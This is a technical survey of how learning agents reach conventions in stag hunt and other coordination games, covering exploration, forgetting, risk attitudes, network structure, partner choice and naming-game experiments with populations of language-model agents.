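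Under the Bush-Mosteller rule, one mistaken defection can greatly weaken an agent's habit of cooperating. In the *Games* model, by contrast, playing Hare by mistake after 100 rounds of joint Stag lowers an agent's chance of playing Stag by only about 0.0025, even with a learning rate of 1. Hare has earned almost nothing over those rounds, so the model's rule barely reinforces it.

Failed attempts to cooperate also do less harm in the *Games* model, where playing Stag alone never lowers an agent's chance of playing Stag again. If the pair has already succeeded together, it raises that chance, because the rule reinforces an action according to its total earnings. The partner got an extra reward for defecting in the Bush-Mosteller simulations, but here the partner earns no more than usual from Hare.

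### Exploration in Q-learning

Machine learners often choose actions at random on purpose, to find out what they pay. In Q-learning with a softmax choice, the temperature sets how much they explore. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study a smooth version of this rule that follows the average motion. If x and y are the two agents' chances of playing Stag, T is the exploration rate and time is in suitable units, the first agent's motion in Stag and Hare is

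rate of change of ln(x / (1 − x)) = (y − 0.75) − T × ln(x / (1 − x)).

The first term is the payoff advantage of Stag, as in the replicator dynamics. The second term moves the agent toward choosing each action with equal probability, more strongly at higher exploration rates.

The agents' strategies stop changing when the two terms balance for both agents. Each such resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent plays better actions more often but never plays any action with certainty. Solving the equation for Stag and Hare gives these resting points, where both agents have the same chance of playing Stag.

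| Exploration rate | Stable, near Hare | Unstable | Stable, near Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.829 | 0.992 |
| 0.1 | 0.0006 | none | none |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.42 | none | none |

As exploration increases, the unstable point and the stable point near Stag move toward each other. They meet at about 0.92 when the exploration rate is 0.07, and both disappear at higher rates. The point near Hare never disappears but moves toward even odds. The temperature of 0.25 in the earlier three-round example is therefore too high for a pair to settle on Stag.

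No exploration rate produces a resting point where the agents choose Stag with a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. In that range, Stag has a lower average payoff than Hare and exploration pulls the agents toward even odds, so both effects lower the probability of Stag. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that every symmetric coordination game has a similar gap between one half and the mixed equilibrium.

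Because of this gap, a temporary increase in exploration can have a permanent effect. Suppose a pair has settled on Stag with an exploration rate of 0.05, and both agents raise it to 0.1. The resting point near Stag disappears and the pair moves to Hare. If they then lower the rate back to 0.05, the point near Stag returns, but the pair stays on Hare because it is now far below the unstable point at 0.829.

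Leonardos and Piliouras simulate this in a stag hunt where each agent gets 3 for joint Stag and 1.5 for joint Hare. An agent that plays Stag alone gets 0, and its partner gets 2. The agents started close to joint Stag, raised their exploration rates and then lowered them to zero. They ended on joint Hare, which is risk-dominant because Stag is the better choice only against a partner that plays it more than 60 percent of the time.

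One agent can cause this switch alone. In Stag and Hare, an agent with an exploration rate above about 0.23 plays Stag less than 75 percent of the time, even if its partner always plays Stag. The partner then does better with Hare. Once the partner has switched, the first agent has no reason to go back to Stag when it stops exploring.

If the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant, the same cycle of exploration moves pairs out of the worse match. This resolves the apparent conflict with the *Games* simulations, where Stag was risk-dominant. In the battle of the sexes, neither match is better for both players, and the outcome depends on when and how much each agent explores. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that exploration can raise or lower payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor, even in games this simple.

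Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, ask how much exploration leaves only one resting point when there are more players and actions. They draw the payoffs at random, with a correlation c between different players' payoffs for the same outcome. For many players with many actions each, their calculations suggest that the critical exploration rate is close to

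(1 + c) × √(e × (number of players − 1)),

in units adjusted for the number of actions, where e is about 2.718. With ten players, the formula gives 4.9 for unrelated payoffs and 9.9 for identical payoffs. The more the players' interests agree, the more matches can sustain themselves, and the more randomness it takes to remove all but one.

Chan and colleagues tested the theory in games with two, three and five players. For each setting, they generated 40 games and started the learners from 100 random points in each. The simulations broadly agreed with the predicted boundary, although the theory tended to overestimate the critical rate, especially when payoffs were unrelated.

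When there is only one resting point, the starting point no longer matters, but the outcome may still be poor. Above the critical rate, the only resting point in Stag and Hare is near Hare. Chan and colleagues suggest the critical rate as a reasonable choice because it avoids the worst outcomes, but they leave open which rate would give the highest payoffs.

### When forgetting removes an equilibrium

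Forgetting has a similar effect in experience-weighted attraction learning. Pangallo and colleagues show that agents who forget old payoffs can be unable to stay at the inefficient match, so they always reach the better one. Their main analysis assumes that agents give full weight to forgone payoffs and add payoffs up instead of averaging them.

Suppose the agent keeps a fraction φ of its old attractions each round, so its forgetting rate is 1 − φ. If Stag pays 0.25 more than Hare in every round, Stag's lead in attraction grows until forgetting removes 0.25 a round, and it levels off at 0.25 / (1 − φ). This is 2.5 for a forgetting rate of 0.1 and 0.5 for a rate of 0.5. Softmax then divides the lead by the temperature, so the resting points depend only on the forgetting rate multiplied by the temperature.

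The product of the temperature and the forgetting rate plays the same role as the exploration rate in smooth Q-learning. In Stag and Hare, the resting point near Stag disappears when this product exceeds 0.07. At a temperature of 0.25, a pair can therefore settle on Stag only if each agent forgets less than about 28 percent of its attractions each round.

Forgetting thus removes the efficient match in Stag and Hare, whereas Pangallo and colleagues emphasize cases where it removes the inefficient one. The difference again comes from risk dominance. In their notation, the match that survives depends on the sign of

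B = (a + b − c − d) / 4,

where a and b are the payoffs from the first action when the partner plays the first or second action, and c and d are the corresponding payoffs from the second action. B is positive exactly when the first action is risk-dominant. In Stag and Hare it is −0.125, so Hare survives.

In another game, each player gets 5 for one match, 4 for the other and 1 for a mismatch. B is 0.25, and the better match is also risk-dominant. The resting point near the worse match disappears when the forgetting rate times the temperature exceeds about 1.15. Every pair then ends up near the better match, wherever it starts. A larger payoff gap between the two matches lowers the forgetting rate needed for this.

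If attractions are averages of past payoffs, the forgetting rate does not change the resting points in coordination games. The difference between the two actions' attractions settles at their current payoff difference at any forgetting rate, so of these two parameters, only the temperature affects the resting points.

Two agents with perfect memory can stay in a mismatch if they give little weight to foregone payoffs. In the game that pays 5, 4 and 1, this can happen when the weight is below 1/5. Each agent keeps receiving 1, while the 4 or 5 it could have received counts for less than 1. In Stag and Hare, even a small weight on foregone payoffs makes a mismatch unstable, because the agent playing Stag alone receives nothing.

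### Risk-seeking and risk-averse learners

Exploration and forgetting favor the risk-dominant match among agents who care about average payoffs, but agents with a taste for risk can favor the other match. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies a population in which one random agent at a time reconsiders its action. The agent usually picks the action it values more, given how many others play each action, but occasionally makes a mistake.

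The agents value an uncertain payoff u at

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(βu)),

where β (beta) measures their attitude to risk. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs and makes them risk-seeking, while a negative β makes them risk-averse. As β approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average.

In Stag and Hare, such an agent prefers Stag if the share of the population playing it is above

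(e^(0.75β) − 1) / (e^β − 1).

The threshold is 0.75 for a risk-neutral agent. In a population of 100, it takes about 75 mistakes to move everyone from Hare to Stag and only 25 to move them back. As mistakes become rare, the population therefore spends nearly all its time on Hare. If β is 4, the threshold falls to 0.36. Moving from Hare to Stag then takes 36 mistakes and moving back takes 65, so Stag is stochastically stable.

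The switch happens when β is about 2.44. An agent with this β is strongly risk-seeking and would value an even chance of 1 or nothing as highly as a certain 0.75. If agents make mistakes less often when those mistakes would lose them more payoff, as under the logit rule, the switch happens at about 3.59, calculated by the same method.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove the general result for two-action games in which coordinating on one action gives a higher payoff but the other action has a better worst case. Each such game has a critical β. A sufficiently large population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium above this value and the safer one below it. If the same equilibrium has both advantages, the population selects it whatever its attitude to risk. For games with more actions, they show that strong enough risk-seeking or risk aversion has the same effect, provided one equilibrium meets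 a stricter version of the payoff or worst-case condition.

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the less risk-averse learning programs settled on Stag and the most risk-averse ones on Hare.

These programs estimate each agent's payoffs and compute an equilibrium for every situation. In that equilibrium, each agent chooses partly at random and prepares for its partner to behave somewhat worse than expected. With enough randomness and caution, the equilibrium is unique, and small errors in the estimates change it only slightly. A program that looks for Nash equilibria is less stable, since a tiny estimation error can reverse its choice when one match is worth 1 and the other 0.99. The caution has a drawback in Stag and Hare, where enough of it makes Hare the unique equilibrium.

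### Anticipating how the partner learns

Policy gradient methods adjust an agent's choice probabilities in the direction that raises its expected payoff. Like the replicator dynamics, they can reach different equilibria from different starting points. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reach Stag more often if they take each other's learning into account.

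In one experiment, pairs of agents started from each of the 441 points on a 21-by-21 grid of probabilities. Ordinary policy gradients led to cooperation from 27.0 percent of the points, compared with 42.6 percent for a method called Meta-MAPG. This method adds two corrections to the usual update, which account for how an agent's current behavior affects its own later learning and its partner's.

A simple version of the second correction shows why it helps in Stag and Hare. The first agent's expected payoff is xy + 0.75(1 − x), so a small increase in x normally changes it at a rate of y − 0.75. Now suppose the agent expects its partner to change y by η(x − 0.75) before the next round, where η (eta) is the size of the partner's step. Taking this into account, the rate becomes

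y + η(x − 0.75) − 0.75 + ηx.

The last term is the benefit from teaching the partner to play Stag, and it is always positive. If x and y are both 0.7 and η is 0.2, an ordinary learner has a rate of −0.05 and moves toward Hare, while an agent that anticipates its partner's learning has a rate of 0.08 and moves toward Stag. When x and y are both 0.5, its rate is still −0.2, so anticipation mainly helps pairs that are already close to the boundary.

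In the grid experiment, nearly all the starting points that switched to cooperation were near the boundary, and none switched away from cooperation. In a separate test with 100 paired runs, correcting for the agent's own learning left the success rate at 27 percent, while correcting only for the partner's learning raised it to 42 percent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding rates were 8 and 32 percent. Making ordinary policy gradients take equally large steps did not help.

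Stronger corrections led to cooperation more often in the stag hunt, from up to 62.8 percent of starting points. But a permanent correction also shifts the resting points, so the agents may not settle exactly at an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose fading out the correction once the agents are close to the desired equilibrium, and they prove that ordinary learning can then reach it. Fading made little difference in their stag hunt, where the success rate was 42.5 percent with it and 41.25 percent without.

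The evidence for neural networks is much weaker. In a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the median return was zero for every method. Learners with only the partner correction had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners, but nearly all of that average came from a single run with a return of 117. Fading out the correction at a fixed time failed in all 25 runs.

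### What the agents need to know

Some of these methods require much more information than payoff-based learning allows.

| Method | Information beyond the agent's own actions and payoffs |
|---|---|
| Rule in the *Games* model | The payoff for joint Stag, to scale each step |
| Q-learning | None |
| Ordinary policy gradient | None |
| EWA with full weight on foregone payoffs | What the other action would have earned |
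| Risk-sensitive best response | The payoff table and the share of the population playing each action |
| Strategically robust learning | Estimates of every agent's payoffs |
| Policy gradient that anticipates learning | A model of how the other agents update, including their payoffs |

The mathematical results for Q-learning describe agents that respond to the average payoff of each action. A real Q-learner has to estimate those averages from its own experience. If it has almost stopped playing Stag, its estimate of Stag's average payoff may be far out of date.

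The rule in the *Games* model is close to payoff-based learning, but it divides each total by the joint Stag payoff, which an agent that has never played Stag with its partner would not know. The agent could instead divide by the highest payoff it has received so far. Its first Hare payoff would then count as the best possible result, and at a learning rate of 1 the agent would play only Hare from then on.

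## Assigned partners: fixed pairs, random meetings and networks

Most of the agents so far have faced the same partner in every round. But drivers, traders and colleagues deal with many people, and often can't choose whom they meet. In this section, agents can't choose their partners, so they can learn only what to play.

### One partner or many

In a fixed pair, an agent drifts toward Stag if its partner plays Stag with a probability above 0.75. If agents meet at random, the average probability among all the others must exceed 0.75 instead, so each agent's influence is spread across the population. When an agent raises its probability of playing Stag by 0.1, a fixed partner's expected payoff from Stag also rises by 0.1, but in a population of 101, everyone else's rises by only 0.001.

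Random meetings therefore tend to lead the whole population to the same action. Suppose 1,000 agents have starting chances of playing Stag spread evenly between 0 and 1, and learn slowly enough to follow the average path. In fixed pairs, about 160 end up on Stag, because Stag's basin covers 16 percent of the starting points. If they meet at random, the average chance of Stag starts at 0.5, so Hare is the better action for everyone and all 1,000 end up on Hare. Random meetings can also help agents reach Stag. With starting chances spread between 0.6 and 1, the average is 0.8 and everyone moves to Stag, while at least 14 percent of fixed pairs would go to Hare because both agents start below 0.75.

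Luck also matters less in a large population. A lucky first round can move a fixed pair of Roth-Erev learners much of the way to the threshold. Among 100 such agents with starting propensities of 1, lucky and unlucky meetings mostly cancel out. Their average chance after the first round is about 0.47, with a standard deviation of only 0.016, so the population is unlikely to jump past the threshold.

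Simulations show the same contrast. *The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning* (Zschache, 2017) compares Roth-Erev learners with agents that use melioration, a simple form of Q-learning. A meliorating agent tracks the average payoff of each action and plays the one with the higher average, but picks at random 10 percent of the time. Most of the 50,000 fixed pairs had coordinated by round 1,000, many of them on a match that was neither payoff-dominant nor risk-dominant. In groups of 50 where each agent had several partners, the risk-dominant match prevailed whenever the game had one.

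### Brief encounters in a prisoner's dilemma

One study seems to point the other way. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection. After an encounter of about 10,000 rounds, each agent shifts its strategy slightly in the direction that would have earned it more against that partner.

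When the agents stayed in fixed pairs, most pairs learned to defect and the average payoff fell to just above 1. When every agent got a new random partner after each encounter, the average payoff fell at first, then rose to 3. Most agents still learned to defect early on, but a few kept strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. Once defection was common, these few gained by becoming more willing to cooperate. Agents who met them gained by cooperating in return, whereas two defectors in a fixed pair never meet such an agent.

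Risk dominance can reconcile this with Zschache's result. Suppose the agents had only the two plans that turned Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects. In a round where only one agent defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Over 10,000 rounds, two conditional cooperators would earn 30,000 each and two defectors 10,000 each. In a mixed pair, the defector would earn 10,004 and the cooperator 9,999. By the threshold formula, conditional cooperation is the better plan if more than about one partner in 20,000 follows it. It is both payoff-dominant and strongly risk-dominant, so a large population should find it. The real simulation has many more strategies, but the comparison suggests that the length of the encounters largely explains Zschache's result.

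Few of these favorable results apply to Stag and Hare. McAvoy and colleagues found the best outcomes in stag hunts only when the average of the two mismatched payoffs exceeded the payoff for joint Hare. In Stag and Hare, that average is 0.375, half the payoff for joint Hare. The agents in the study also know the payoffs and can calculate how a small change in strategy would do against the current partner, although a version that tried nearby strategies and kept the better ones gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma.

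Changing partners can make coordination harder. In a version of the battle of the sexes, agents in fixed pairs came close to the highest average payoff because one learned to insist on its preferred outcome and the other to give way. Agents with changing partners had trouble dividing those roles.

### How much assortment Stag needs

Meetings in a large population may be only partly random. Let x be the share of agents who play Stag and r the assortment. With probability r, an agent meets someone who plays the same action, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. A Stag player then meets another Stag player with probability

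r + (1 − r)x.

This is also the average payoff from Stag. Hare always pays 0.75, so Stag does better when

r + (1 − r)x > 0.75, or r > (0.75 − x) / (1 − x).

| Share playing Stag | Stag does better if assortment is above |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |

A Stag player gets nothing only if the meeting is random and the random partner plays Hare, which happens with probability (1 − r)(1 − x). Stag earns more than Hare if this probability is below 0.25. If r is above 0.75, the probability is below 0.25 for any x, so even a tiny minority of Stag players earns more than the Hare players. If r is 0.5, Stag players must make up more than half the population to earn more.

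Other stag hunts need less assortment. In the game with payoffs of 4 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone, a tiny minority of cooperators does better than the defectors once r is above 0.25, because the defectors mostly meet each other and earn about 1.

The formula compares averages over everyone who plays each action, but a payoff-based learner responds only to its own payoffs. For example, 50 agents might form a ring in which each plays with its two neighbors and 25 in a row play Stag. On average, 96 percent of a Stag player's neighbors also play Stag, so r is 0.92 and the Stag players earn an average of 0.96. But the two at the ends of the row each have one neighbor who plays Hare, so they earn only 0.5. If they learn to play Hare, the next two agents become the ends, and the row can shrink until nobody plays Stag.

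### Learning on a fixed network

Zschache ran 1,000 groups of 50 agents on rings like this one. Each agent kept a single record of its payoffs and did not distinguish between its neighbors. The meliorating agents ended up playing the risk-dominant match whenever there was one, even if its payoff was lower than the other match's.

This happens because an agent at the border between two rows has one neighbor playing each action, so the risk-dominant action gives it a higher payoff and spreads. A fixed pair has no such border, so once both agents play Stag, neither has a neighbor playing Hare that would lead it to switch.

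If neither match is risk-dominant, the border between clusters can stay in place. In a Zschache game where both matches pay 10 and a mismatch pays nothing, rings of agents with two neighbors each split into stable clusters. An agent at the edge of a cluster gets 10 from one neighbor and nothing from the other, and switching would earn it the same total. When agents had 20 neighbors each, about half of the groups agreed on one action within 1,000 rounds. With 40 or more neighbors, all groups did, and about half agreed on each action. Replacing some links to near neighbors with links to random agents also made agreement easier, as long as agents had enough neighbors.

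The learning rule mainly affected speed. In fixed pairs, meliorating agents settled after about 100 rounds, while Roth-Erev learners took more than 10,000 in some games. On the rings, Roth-Erev learners moved in the same direction, but in the hardest games a million rounds weren't enough for them to settle. A convention that such agents would eventually reach may therefore never appear in practice.

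The outcome of experience-weighted attraction learning can depend on the agents' memory and attention. In *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games*, Guo (2023) studies a smooth version of this rule on any connected network. He proves that play settles from almost every starting point instead of cycling. If the agents are forgetful enough, or choose randomly enough, they all end up favoring the risk-dominant action, whatever the network and wherever they started. Guo assumes that playing the safe action alone gives a lower payoff than matching on it. In Stag and Hare the two payoffs are equal, but both proofs still hold.

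With long memories, many more patterns can last, including some that are not Nash equilibria. For example, a Stag player at the end of a row earns 0.5 per neighbor and would have earned 0.75 from Hare. If it gives foregone payoffs a weight of δ, the attraction of Stag grows by 0.5 and that of Hare by 0.75δ. It stays on Stag if δ is below 2/3, even though it would earn more from Hare. Its neighbor on Hare doesn't switch either, because the attraction of Hare grows by 0.75 and that of Stag by at most 0.5. Rows of Stag and Hare players can then exist side by side indefinitely. In Zschache's simulations, agents at the border did not get stuck like this because they regularly explored the other action and saw its payoff.

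Guo also gives an example where one very forgetful agent preserves a minority convention in a network of six agents. The network's only pure-strategy Nash equilibria have everyone playing the same action. With the forgetful agent, a third pattern becomes stable, in which half of the network keeps playing the payoff-dominant action. The forgetful agent mostly plays the other action, but it plays the payoff-dominant one 18 percent of the time, just enough to keep its neighbor from switching.

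When both matches give the same payoff and all agents start nearly indifferent, a weighted average of their initial leanings determines which action they settle on. The average gives more weight to agents who are well connected or forget slowly, and usually to those whose choices closely follow their attractions.

### Markers and group norms

Agents may also treat partners differently based on an observable trait, such as dress or accent. In *The emergence of segregation*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2020) gave each of 500 agents one of two permanent markers. The agents use the Bush-Mosteller rule and keep separate probabilities for partners with the same marker and partners with the other marker. The payoff is 1.5 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Half of the meetings are random and half are between agents with the same marker, so 75 percent of all meetings are within a group.

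In the simulation mentioned earlier, the outcome depended on the aspiration level. Agents who aspired to 1 or less were satisfied with every outcome, repeated whatever action they happened to try, and matched only about half the time. Agents who aspired to more than 1.25 were so disappointed by mismatches that they kept switching, and they also matched only about half the time. At aspiration levels between these, nearly all meetings ended in a match. Each marker group settled on its own action for meetings among its members, and the population as a whole settled on one action for mixed meetings.

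Norms for meetings within groups formed first, because agents got more practice at those meetings. At an aspiration level of 1.22, close to the upper limit, the norm for meetings between groups broke down while the norms within groups survived. Two populations that never mixed developed the same norms about as often as expected by chance, but a small, steady exchange of members was enough to make their norms match.

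When one match paid more than the other, every agent learned to play it and the markers stopped mattering. In Ozaita and colleagues' example, the better match pays 1.75 and the other 1.5, and an agent that plays the better action alone gets 0.75 while its partner gets 1. By the threshold formula, the better action is worth playing when the partner plays it with a probability above one half. Neither match is risk-dominant, so risk does not favor the lower-paying one. The result therefore does not show that agents with markers would learn to play Stag.

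In Stag and Hare, markers could protect a group that already plays Stag. Suppose one group plays Stag, the other plays Hare, and 75 percent of meetings are within a group. If the Stag players cannot see the markers, they earn 0.75 on average, the same as the Hare players. If they can see the markers, they can play Stag with their own group and Hare with the other, and earn about 0.94. But markers do not help a group start playing Stag, because an agent still earns more from Stag than from Hare only if its partners within the group play Stag more than 75 percent of the time.

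### Conventions among language models

Researchers have recently also used populations of language-model agents to test how conventions form. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. The prompt lists both agents' choices and the agent's own payoffs from its last five rounds, but does not mention a wider population.

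With each of four models, every population came to use a single letter. Populations of up to 200 agents did too. In a version with two letters, a model repeated a successful first choice 99.4 percent of the time and dropped an unsuccessful one 97.3 percent of the time. This looks like a Bush-Mosteller learner with a learning rate near one and an aspiration level between the two payoffs. But with only two letters, an agent that drops its failed letter switches to its partner's letter, so the same behavior also fits a belief learner.

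Experiments with ten letters can distinguish belief-based from payoff-based learning, and they favor beliefs. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, compared the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, which see their payoffs, with two simple rules. One predicts the partner's next letter from the letters recent partners used, and the other picks the letter with the best average payoff. Both rules did far better than chance, but the first fit the choices better at every memory length, so the agents do not learn purely from payoffs.

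Their conventions nevertheless form clusters much like Zschache's. The agents played on eight networks, each with 16 agents who had three neighbors apiece. By the end, agents matched in most meetings on every network, but more competing letters remained on networks with tight clusters and long paths between them. Agents that linked different clusters matched least often because their neighbors disagreed.

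A longer memory made the clustered networks settle faster and the others settle more slowly. With ten remembered rounds instead of two, the clustered networks settled in about 190 rounds rather than 926, while the others took 615 rather than 419. A long memory helps a neighborhood keep its own letter, but it also prolongs old disagreements where everyone is closely connected.

Chance also matters less in large groups of these agents, as it does with simpler learners. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible short history, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger populations. In small groups, either word could win. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word, although both words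 earned the same reward. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A single agent's first choices do not reliably predict which word a group will settle on. A single Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Ashery and colleagues trace such reversals and biases to the way agents react to mixed histories. One model initially had no preference between Q and M but favored M by its third choice. After two failures, it was more likely to choose M than to choose Q after the same failures with the letters swapped. Small differences like this give one option a larger basin of attraction, as risk dominance does for Hare.

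Researchers dispute how much of this is learning. Barrie and Törnberg's *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) points out that the models may recognize the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Ashery's team answers in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that contamination alone cannot explain dynamics that differ from model to model. An agent that recognizes the game could predict that its group will probably agree on a letter, but not which letter.

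A shared preference for certain names is a more serious problem, since agents that all favour the same name can agree with little learning. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 12 small open-weight models, and 10 of them formed conventions. When he shuffled the list of names separately for each agent, seven of the eight models he tested still converged every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Interaction and the common starting point therefore both contribute to convergence. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so the order of the names cannot explain their results.

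The outcomes are also fragile. One of Bin Tareaf's models formed a convention in 90 percent of runs, but never did so when he presented the same description of the agent as a table instead of a sentence. More broadly, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) warns against inferring a model's norms from the payoffs, because instructions and training affect what the model treats as being at stake. None of these naming games makes agents choose between a high payoff and a safe one, so they show how agents reach agreement, but not whether they would agree on Stag.

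### No way to leave a bad partner

Assigned matching can explain why some groups agree quickly and others slowly, and why neighborhoods keep different conventions. But when a partner keeps producing low payoffs, an agent can only respond by changing its own action. The Stag player at the end of the row earns 1 from one neighbor and 0 from the other. It has to split its rounds evenly between them, so it averages 0.5 and learns to play Hare with both. If it could spend more than three quarters of its rounds with the neighbor who plays Stag, it would earn more than Hare pays, and the row would stop shrinking.

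## Learning whom to meet

The Stag player at the end of the row can learn to favor the neighbor who also plays Stag if it uses the Roth-Erev rule with propensities for partners. In the model that Skyrms and Pemantle built on this idea, each agent has a weight for every other agent, and each round has three steps:

1. Each agent picks one other agent to visit. The chance of picking a particular agent is that agent's share of the visitor's total weight.
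2. The host accepts the visit, and the two play a game.
3. Each adds its payoff from the game to its weight for the other.

All weights start at 1, so in a group of ten, each agent first visits each of the other nine with probability 1/9. Every agent makes one visit a round but can receive up to nine, so a popular agent may play ten games in a round. In this version of the model, agents learn only whom to visit and never change their action.

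### When all partners are equally good

Skyrms and Pemantle start with two games in which no partner is better than any other. In Friends I, the visitor gets 1 and the host gets 0. In Friends II, both get 1.

In Friends I, each agent's weights behave like a Pólya urn with one color for each possible partner. Agents tend to repeat visits they happened to make early on, and these accidental preferences last. Skyrms and Pemantle prove that an agent's final visiting probabilities are equally likely to be any set of numbers that add up to one, and that they don't depend on any other agent's. With nine possible partners, an agent's favorite ends up with an average of 31 percent of its visits, and its least favorite with about 1 percent.

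In Friends II, a visit also makes the host more likely to visit the visitor. Both add 1 after every meeting, so two agents always have the same weight for each other. They may still visit each other at different rates, because the same weight is a smaller share of a popular agent's larger total. If the two agents' totals are W₁ and W₂, the weight between them grows each round by an average fraction of

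1/W₁ + 1/W₂.

Weights between unpopular agents therefore grow fastest relative to their size, and the totals even out. In the long run, any two agents visit each other equally often. Three agents can satisfy this condition only if each divides its visits evenly between the other two. Groups of four or more can satisfy it in many ways, and which one they reach is again random.

Simulated groups of three often take a very long time to reach this outcome. In *Learning to Network* (Skyrms and Pemantle, 2004), some groups instead seemed to settle on a pattern in which two agents always visited the third, whom the paper calls "Ms. Popular". One group stayed near this pattern for 5,000,000 rounds.

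The growth formula explains why the pattern can't last and why it takes so long to disappear. Ms. Popular's total is twice that of each of her visitors. If each visitor's total is W, the weight between a visitor and Ms. Popular grows by a fraction 1.5/W per round, and the weight between the two visitors grows by 2/W. The weight between the visitors therefore catches up, but their chance of choosing each other grows only as the cube root of the number of rounds. For that chance to rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the number of rounds must increase a thousandfold.

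This is much less of a problem in groups of 20 or more, because early luck almost always leaves them close to one of the many patterns that can last.

In theory, all of these structures would disappear if agents sometimes ignored their weights and chose a partner at random, because the only stable outcome would then be for everyone to visit everyone else equally often. But reaching that outcome can take even longer. In Friends I, if a share ε of visits is random, an agent's preferences fade roughly as the number of rounds to the power −ε. With 1 percent random visits, the number of rounds would have to double a hundred times for a preference to shrink by half.

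### How Stag and Hare players sort themselves

Now suppose that each agent always plays Stag or always plays Hare, and that visitor and host both learn from their payoffs. In a group with five of each, a Stag player has a 4 in 9 chance of meeting another Stag player on its first visit, so it earns 0.44 on average, while a Hare player earns 0.75.

Skyrms and Pemantle prove that, without discounting or random visits, Stag players end up visiting only Stag players and Hare players only Hare players. Pemantle restates the theorem in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* for groups with at least two of each type.

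When a Stag player meets a Hare player, it gets 0, so its weight for that partner stays at 1 forever. Its weights for other Stag players keep growing, and its chance of visiting a Hare player therefore goes to zero.

Hare players get 0.75 from anyone, so their own visits give them no reason to prefer each other. If only these visits counted, their preferences would remain as random as in Friends I. But they also learn as hosts. Once the Stag players stop visiting them, all their visitors are Hare players, and each visit adds 0.75 to the host's weight for that visitor.

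This second process is much slower. Near the sorted state, a Stag player's chance of visiting a Hare player falls roughly as one over the number of rounds, while a Hare player's chance of visiting a Stag player falls only as one over its square root. Following the average path for five players of each type gives these approximate figures:

| Rounds played | Chance that a Stag player visits a Hare player | Chance that a Hare player visits a Stag player |
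|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |

The Stag players don't have to wait for the Hare players to finish sorting, because a visit from a Hare player gives them a payoff of 0 and their own visits soon earn nearly 1 each. The agents sort completely without knowing who plays which strategy. Complete sorting corresponds to an assortment of 1, well above the 0.75 that even a tiny minority of Stag players needs to earn more than the Hare players.

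The speed depends on the payoff for playing Stag alone being exactly 0. If every payoff were 0.25 higher, a Stag player would get a small reward for meeting a Hare player. By the same approximation, the two types would still separate, but Stag players would do so about as slowly as Hare players, with each type's chance of visiting the other falling as the number of rounds to the power −0.4.

### Discounting and closed groups

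In the model so far, agents remember every payoff in full. With discounting, partners that an agent no longer meets fade from its choices.

In Friends I, each agent eventually visits only one partner, just as a discounted Pólya urn settles on one color. Skyrms and Pemantle prove that in Friends II the group breaks up into pairs and stars. The members of a pair visit only each other. In a star, one agent divides its visits among several others, who visit only that agent.

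Most simulated groups in Friends II ended in pairs, and rare random visits make pairs even more likely. Suppose two outer members of different stars meet by accident. Both get a reward, so they may start visiting each other and abandon their old centers, who still have other visitors. An accidental meeting between members of two different pairs doesn't have this effect, because their old partners keep visiting them and renewing the old links, while the new link can fade. As random visits become rarer, the group therefore spends nearly all its time in pairs, with one star of three if the number of agents is odd.

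Larger closed groups appear when agents meet in threes. In *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms study Three's Company, a game in which each agent invites two others every round. It chooses a pair with probability proportional to the product of its weights for them. Each of the three then adds 1 to its weights for the other two.

They prove that with any discounting at all, a population of six or more splits into closed cliques of three, four or five agents. A group of six can't last because it can divide into two groups of three that need nobody else. If by chance everyone invites only members of their own three for long enough, the weights between the two groups shrink so much that the agents may never mix again. A group of five can't split this way because two of its members would be left without a third.

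The simulations seemed to contradict the theorem. Pemantle and Skyrms ran 1,000 groups of six for up to a million rounds at each of several discount factors. When agents multiplied their old weights by 0.5, every group split into two cliques of three. The same split occurred in 994 groups at a factor of 0.6, in only 13 at 0.7, and in none at 0.8, where all six agents were still meeting one another at the end.

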